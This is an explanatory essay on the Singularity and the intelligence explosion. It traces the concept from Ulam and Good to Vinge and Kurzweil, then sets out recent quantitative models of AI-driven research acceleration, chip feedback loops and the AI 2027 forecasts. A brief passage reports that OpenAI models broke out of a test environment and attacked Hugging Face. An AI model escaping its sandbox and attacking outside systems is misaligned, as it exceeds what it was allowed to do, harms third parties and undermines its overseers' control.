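# The Singularity as an Intelligence Explosion: How AI Could Compress Decades of Discovery into Years

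## What the word Singularity has meant

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by very fast technological change. Some writers hope for it and others fear it, and they have used the word to mean different things: a steepening curve of invention, a future that nobody can foresee because minds greater than ours will shape it, or a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. In recent work on artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to speed. AI that can do research would speed up the improvement of AI itself, a process called an intelligence explosion, and decades of progress would then happen in a few years. These meanings are easily confused, and some of the people who argue over whether a Singularity is coming, or has already come, are talking about different things.

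### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word goes back to a conversation between John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, and his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. After von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam wrote the memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled that they had once talked about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life in its familiar form could not go on. Ulam gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. It is also uncertain whose phrase it was, because Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence before but not in this one.

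SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes the mathematical kind as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Near an essential singularity, however, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A page later Ulam borrows another term from the same branch of mathematics, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. Such an extension fails at a singularity. If Ulam chose the word with care, the original remark was about the failure of extrapolation and had little to do with infinite speed. But one sentence of reminiscence is weak evidence for this reading, and Ulam (1957) had told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he wrote the first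 draft in haste.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion" rather than a singularity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could then do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists forerunners of the idea, including Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would outstrip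 human powers before long and Good's own first description of the explosion in 1959.

Good was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomic, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for this estimate, though much of his argument rests on it and on the word "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the gains need not stay the same size or come faster and faster. If every generation took a year to build and brought half the improvement of the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first, however long the series continued. Cunningham, Althoff and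 colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds the loop back.

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, as well as the January 1983 *Omni* passage that put his idea into print. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past, which he likened to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Light cannot escape from inside a black hole's edge, the event horizon, so nobody outside can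 see what lies within. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity in the middle, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future break down. Vinge was worried partly as a novelist, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between.

Ten years later Vinge (1993) developed the image into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought an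 ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.) Vinge argued that progress driven by such an intelligence would be much faster and would include creating still greater intelligences on a still shorter time scale. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, he noted, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran those simulations at far higher speed would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Vinge concluded that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

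Vinge distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who he thought was still describing normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. If a great many AI systems, none cleverer than a good scientist, produced a century's worth of new medicines and machines in a decade, that would count as a Singularity by the speed of progress, but not by Vinge's test.

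### Three schools and their quarrel

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the word famous and shifted its emphasis again. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay, he described what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology provides tools for making the next, so change speeds up, and when one method reaches its limits, inventors find another and the acceleration continues. By this reckoning, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Kurzweil got such dates by extending the curves of past trends. His Singularity is a very steep part of a smooth curve, and he doubted that anything on it would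 literally become infinite.

By 2007 the senses had become badly tangled. Writing for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. (Superintelligence, in the table, means minds vastly more powerful than human ones.)

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
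| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can forecast with fair precision when a technology will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Nobody can know what a mind greater than their own would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
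| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the loop surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims are compatible and support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes a forecast for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If change follows smooth curves, the forecast is sound. If there is an event horizon, the forecaster is trying to outguess a greater mind, which on that view nobody can do. If there is an intelligence explosion, the forecast underestimates the pace of change, because research would run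 at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because someone who says that the feedback loop will end in superintelligence is already predicting part of what lies beyond the horizon.

In its strong form, the event-horizon claim is the weakest of the three. It is based on the example that you could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, only if you played at its level. That is true, but a spectator who can't predict its moves can still predict who will win.

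Vinge was less of a purist than the scheme suggests. His 1993 paper uses a hardware trend to date the Singularity, attributes it to a feedback loop much like Good's, and only at the end says that prediction fails beyond it. These ideas are consistent because the paper uses the trend only to forecast events up to the point where prediction fails. Anyone who accepts that limit cannot consistently use the trend to date later events. Vinge's followers would therefore have to reject Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity, because it falls sixteen years after the date he gives for human-level AI.

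### How the word came to mean compressed time

Most of the technical work focused on the intelligence explosion, and as it went on, people largely stopped calling the idea the Singularity. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, says in its entry on the Singularity that it broadly focuses on this meaning. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, earlier writers used "singularity" inconsistently, and the word is no longer used much in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Its glossary also lists "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff". A takeoff is the transition to superintelligence, called hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual.

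Early writing on the Singularity already described it in terms of speed. The dictionary of science fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the Singularity is the time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. Vinge wrote of a million years of change in a century, and Kurzweil of 20,000 years in a century, which is a ratio of two hundred to one. For Vinge, the ratio only illustrated what a greater mind would do. Recent work has made it part of the definition, plausibly because a ratio of speeds doesn't require an unknowable future or anything infinite, and observers can in principle compare it with what happens.

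Meanwhile the heads of AI companies began using the word again. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The phrase comes from Vinge's school, but Altman's picture is closer to Kurzweil's. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and says each wonder soon becomes routine. He also forecasts that systems that can work out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 and that robots that can do tasks in the physical world may arrive in 2027, though such forecasts would be impossible beyond an event horizon in Vinge's strong sense.

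Altman's essay also includes Good's loop. He calls the use of present AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and infers that if people can do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will be quite different. The evidence he gives is thin. He reports hearing from scientists that they are two or three times more productive than before AI, but doesn't measure how fast AI research itself had become. He also leads a company that benefits from the belief.

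Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Altman told an interviewer "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk said much the same. Days earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought the Singularity had not arrived, because the models had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The two men do not clearly disagree, since they use the word differently. Altman means a gradual acceleration during which people remain in charge. Jackson's definition requires AI to be independent of human control, and AI progress could become ten times faster without that happening.

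### Training, compute and the loop

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large collections of numbers. In training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. The developer then runs the model, which is called inference, and can run many copies at once on different tasks. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, and researchers need more of it for experiments to test their ideas. Training is slow compared with inference, which matters a lot for any estimate of speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. But they calculate that if AI matched human experts at AI research and cost no more to run than current systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent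 of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Software quality is how much capability a fixed amount of compute yields. Economists write it as *A*, and some papers call it algorithmic efficiency. It rises when researchers find better algorithms, data or methods. One measure is the amount of training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced this amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year. Software gets special attention in this debate because it can change quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use an improved model in their own research almost at once, whereas better chips typically require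 years of manufacturing and construction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, including research. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter, because the machine must be far better than anyone at all of that work. An intelligence explosion might start without AGI, from a system that is good at AI research but poor at law or poetry.

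Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, not just a single program rewriting its own code. The gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar condition from Yudkowsky's early work: the system must get better at improving, not only at its tasks.

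There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before the process counts as recursive self-improvement. The loosest usage would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, because people use tools to make tools. The strictest requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, uses the phrase "full" recursive self-improvement when discussing systems that can build their own successors. The word "full" is useful because a company can truthfully report that AI helps to build its AI long before that point.

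### What recent definitions have in common, and where they part

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) look further ahead, expecting AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. They call this surge of invention a technology explosion and distinguish it from both AI progress and an industrial explosion, a very rapid growth of physical production that might follow.

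These refer to different quantities. Five years of AI progress could happen in six months without new drugs reaching patients any sooner. Chan and colleagues allow that even AI that is superhuman in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as growth in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". Exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes as long as the last. But if the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that only growth of this general kind contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, although people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff. They add that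 friction typically slows growth in natural systems far before the infinite point. Taken literally, the definition would therefore exclude anything that could happen in a finite world. The most anyone could observe is part of a curve that would reach infinity if it continued.

For most of their analysis, Cunningham and colleagues use a weaker idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This also differs from compression. A company that doubled its pace by buying ten times as many chips would have compressed time, but the process would not be self-sustaining. If progress rose from 10 per cent a year to 11 and then 12 with fixed inputs, that would be self-sustaining acceleration, though hardly anyone would call it a Singularity.

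### AI, discovery and the economy at ten times the pace

The speed-up is the number of years of progress, at the earlier pace, that happen in one calendar year. Suppose it is ten, and suppose first that it applies only to AI. Then a year's progress takes about five weeks. If the new pace began in December 2026, a system that developers would otherwise have finished in December 2036 would be ready in December 2027. A steady speed-up of ten is not a runaway, which would require the speed-up to keep rising.

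MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the same factor applied to discovery in general by packing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. If politics speeds up as well, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. But people would not think any faster than they do now, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the situation to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day.

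If the economy sped up tenfold, it would achieve ten years' growth in one. A country that normally grows by 3 per cent a year would grow by about 34 per cent. Some writers reserve the word Singularity for this kind of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought machine intelligence was likely to cause a great speed-up in growth. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the Singularity as a period of growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail.

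A speed-up in AI does not automatically speed up discovery or the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model AI capabilities and economic output separately. They also divide capabilities into narrow ones, such as finding more efficient algorithms, and the broad ones on which most economic value depends. An AI system could become much better at cutting the cost of training its successor but hardly any better at running a hospital. Economic growth can also advance AI, since a larger economy can pay for more chips and data.

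## The case that AI doing AI research makes progress run away

In the 1980s the cost of a given amount of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to that rate once machines could do the work of computer scientists. With as many artificial scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the next halving would take two years instead of four. In a simplified version of the argument, computing power per dollar doubles in two years. The same money then buys twice as many artificial scientists, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings after that take six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit within four years.

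Solomonoff's own equations are less neat because they include a constant number of human scientists and a fixed yearly budget for machines. If one year's budget at the starting price would buy a machine workforce as large as the human one, computing power per dollar becomes infinite after a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about eleven years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

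This argument depends mainly on the assumptions that doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate of progress and that the next improvement is never harder to find than the last. The second assumption is hard to believe of any mature field. Recent versions of the argument drop it, replace the first with measured values, and focus on gains in software, which a company can replace much sooner than its chips.

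Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a runaway through software alone was plausible. Both later co-wrote the most prominent statement of the case, a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that a coherent route to a runaway exists and that the evidence so far, though preliminary and in places indirect, is consistent with it, but none of them treats a runaway as certain.

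### Around the software loop

Suppose a company runs a million AI systems on its chips, each able to do everything its human researchers do. If these automated researchers find a way to halve the computing needed to run a model equally well, the same chips can run two million of them. If they instead halve the computing needed for training, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, and each automated researcher gets more done. Either way, research effort grows without the company hiring anyone or buying anything. The added effort then goes into finding the next improvement. If that takes less time than the last one did, progress has begun to accelerate.

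Other technologies have also sped up their own development. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for instance, but people have still done most of the designing, so faster computers have sped up only part of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it can take over a growing share of research tasks, so each improvement speeds up more of the process than the last.

They estimate that once AI does all the work, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is based on the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and a little over two years. Some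 of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

AI research is also a likely early candidate for full automation. Nearly all of it happens on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies that build AI have detailed records of how their staff work. These companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this research first.

To make the size of the effect plausible, Chan and colleagues ask readers to imagine the opposite case. If the leading companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers thought ten times more slowly, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is surely right, but it doesn't safely follow that adding researchers or speeding them up would accelerate progress dramatically. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but ninety extra cooks at the same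 stove may add very little. Automated researchers would likewise share a fixed number of chips for their experiments.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a different reason to expect strong returns. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger or faster brains. An AI system could use its discoveries to improve itself, so the record of human progress may understate how much this feedback loop could speed up research. Yudkowsky adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as much evolution as the step before it, which suggests that better minds do not become exponentially harder to reach. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. The evidence also comes from natural selection, which may have been slowed by very different obstacles from those that slow engineers.

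### The size of the automated workforce

An AI model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens a company can generate gives a rough measure of how many automated researchers it could run. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at around ten trillion (10¹³) tokens a day. For the number of tokens in a working day they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced about 500,000 (5 × 10⁵) tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The division is then

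10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. The tokens needed for a day's work might be ten times more or ten times fewer, so Chan and colleagues give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top human researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. The benchmark cannot confirm this, because it measures how much text those models produce in a day, not the quality of their work. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference computing goes to research, which would leave none for its customers.

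Even so, the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far too high. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as much computing for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. If the company then kept nine-tenths of its chips for customers, it would still have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers working around the clock. The weaker step is inferring the speed of progress from the size of the workforce. Twenty million researchers will not make progress thousands of times faster than the few thousand people who do the work now, because many would duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results.

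### The condition for acceleration

To find out whether the loop speeds up or dies away, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to research in general. Let *A* be software quality and *E* research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. When research effort doubles, progress becomes 2^λ times as fast. That is twice as fast if λ is 1, and less than twice as fast if λ is below 1 because researchers get in one another's way.

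The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of software quality divides this growth rate by 2^β. Improvements don't get harder to find if β is 0, while if β is 1, each doubling takes a team of fixed size twice as long as the last.

Full automation ties the two quantities together. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. For improvements that make a model cheaper to run, this is little more than arithmetic, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies. It is less obvious for improvements that make a model more capable. There Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of training yields systems worth twice as many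 researchers, and they call this assumption potentially questionable. Replacing E with kA gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ,

and the proportional growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If β is larger, growth slows, although software quality still rises. When β is positive, the condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

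This ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software quality (A) doubles for each doubling of research effort (E) when software quality grows at a steady rate. Steady growth requires E^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. If r is 1.4, one doubling of research effort produces 1.4 doublings of software quality. Under full automation, those are also 1.4 doublings of research effort, so the next round goes faster. If r were 0.7, each doubling of research effort would produce only 0.7 doublings for the next round, and the acceleration would never begin.

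Solomonoff's argument is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so r has no upper bound and his machines' progress would almost certainly run away. For AI software, Chan and colleagues derive central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields, with wide uncertainty around each.

### A tenfold pace in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues also use those historical estimates to work out how quickly progress could speed up. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.6. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

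For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The rest follows:

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes | Months elapsed at its end | Pace at its end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
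| All later ones | – | just under 19 | infinite |

The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round up to nine and sum the series, 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), which comes to about 17 months.

However, the infinitely many doublings in this series take a finite total of 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or just under 19. In the model, progress therefore goes from a tenfold pace to an infinite one in less than two months. The model must fail by then, because no real system improves infinitely fast, but nobody knows how much earlier. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked equations of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth predicted here, and that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The early rows of the table are more trustworthy than the late ones, since the ninth doubling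 would have to happen in about two weeks, whereas a single large training run now takes three months or more.

The λ value of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 for the same exponent, though they say they know of no good evidence about it. If r stays at about 1.39 but λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about three years instead of 17 months. So even if r is above 1 and progress would accelerate, its speed can remain very uncertain.

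In other respects the calculation is cautious. It starts from today's rate of improvement, which assumes that replacing a few thousand people with millions of automated researchers wouldn't immediately speed up progress. It also holds the number and quality of chips fixed, so growth in either would add to the estimated progress.

### Chips and factories

A feedback loop can amplify itself and still grow slowly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Each neutron in Fermi's reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, but it took two minutes to double because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had been enough to reach 1.0006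 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an analogy, not as evidence about AI. He calls an AI system "prompt critical" if it can use its own improvements quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a fast feedback loop from two slower ones. In the fast one, the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality. The last column of the table shows effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

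| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates once AI has automated this loop and those above it | Further gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a new stock of chips | About 75% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | About 10⁵-fold |

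The delay in the second row comes mostly from the time it takes to make enough chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent rates the industry needs about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Some software improvements avoid the three-month wait because developers can refine a model after its main training in much less time.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order of the table. Chip designers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, outside the AI companies, so there is little data for training AI to do their work. Designers also have to test their ideas on physical objects. Chip production needs capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

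The slowest loop has the best odds because, if robots can build everything needed to make robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time. Any improvement in the robots then makes output more than double, which pushes r above 1. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but Davidson and colleagues point out that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

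All the percentages are judgements informed by data on past research, not calculated from it, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Still, they make the case for runaway progress more robust than it would be with software alone. If r is below 1 for software, AI cannot cause a runaway by rewriting its own code on a fixed stock of chips. A runaway that also draws on better and more numerous chips would still be possible, though its generation time, the time to go once around the loop, would be many months or years.

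### How much progress in one year

Even a loop that accelerates may stop before it achieves much, so Davidson and Houlden simulate how far the software loop would go. Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the mental work going into research by 900. The stock of chips stays fixed. They run the model many times, each time drawing values for the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they consider plausible.

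The first of these quantities is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress when the automated researchers start work. It is much smaller than 900. In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, half of the progress depends on mental work and the other half on computing for experiments, so thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace by a factor of 5.5, the square root of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it by a factor of only 2.8, because they work in parallel and partly duplicate one another's work. Together they give a jump of about 15. An earlier study interviewed five AI researchers, whose estimates work out to about 10 for software. Davidson and Houlden deliberately err on the low side, using a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

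After the jump, the course of progress depends on r. They give it a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assume it falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limit. With the median figures, r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. Progress then starts to slow, though it may still be very fast.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative quantity. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, and they suppose that training the first system able to replace AI researchers will take 10²⁸. If so, the human brain shows that training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient. Better data, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems might multiply that gain by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. Allowing for uncertainty about the brain as well,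 they estimate a total gain of between 10⁶-fold and 10¹⁶-fold. For comparison, the largest gain in training efficiency they found in the record was about a hundredfold in three years.

The results, which they ask readers to treat as rough, are these:

| Years of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | About 60% | About 40% |
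| 10 or more | About 20% | About 10% |

They think that making 30 years of progress in one year would require either implausibly large gains in efficiency or a radically new approach to AI. This is more moderate than some earlier forecasts. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

The 60 per cent figure is the probability of making three years of AI progress in one year from software alone, which can happen without a runaway. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress and more computing power the other half, so software would have to advance at six times its usual pace. The median initial jump is a factor of 8, so holding that pace for a year would be enough, even without further acceleration. Making ten years of progress in one year would require software to average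 twenty times its usual pace. That usually requires both acceleration and distant limits on software progress, and its probability is about 20 per cent.

In comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the authors accepted the criticism that the distance to the limits is far more uncertain than the simulation allows. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Presumably it would also include limits less than a million-fold away, so some explosions would end early.

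These studies are not independent evidence. Davidson is an author of all of them, including the paper by Chan and colleagues, and each draws on the same few data sets about past AI research.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Much of the public first encountered the argument through *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, a company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The background forecasts use a different method from the equations above. They start with an estimate of how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divide it by the speed-up that AI provides at each stage.

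AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the scenario. This is an AI system that does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The next milestone is a system that also matches the best human AI researcher at everything else the job requires. The forecast gives a 15 per cent chance that reaching it takes no further work. Otherwise, people working without AI would need about four years, with an 80 per cent range from one and a half years to ten. But the superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast as people could by themselves, so four years of work would take less than ten months. Better systems developed along the way would speed up progress further and shorten that time. The forecast assumes no increase in the compute used for training.

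The factor of five depends partly on a judgement about how much a shortage of computing power would slow the coders. In interviews for the scenario, AI researchers said that with a tenth of their computing power, their progress would be about 40 per cent slower. If that is right, a huge automated workforce could still get a great deal done with very little computing power per worker. But the researchers were answering a hypothetical question, and Davidson and Houlden used the same interviews for one of their own estimates of the initial jump.

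Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that *AI 2027* fits six years of AI progress into the eight months after the superhuman coder arrives, and about ten years into thirteen months. Their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of a faster explosion, so the scenario is aggressive but not extreme by their standards.

The dates forecast in AI 2027 have since been moved back. According to a note in its *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland changed the model in May 2025 in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with a new model that puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of this delay to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding.

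This change mainly affects when a runaway could start, and has less effect on its speed. It may even make progress somewhat faster in the later stage. Davidson and Houlden point out that AI systems that speed up research before full automation will already have made many of the easier improvements. If those systems contribute less than in the scenario's original forecast, full automation will come later, but the automated workforce will have more of the easy improvements left to find.

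## The case that AI researchers would compress a century of discovery into a decade

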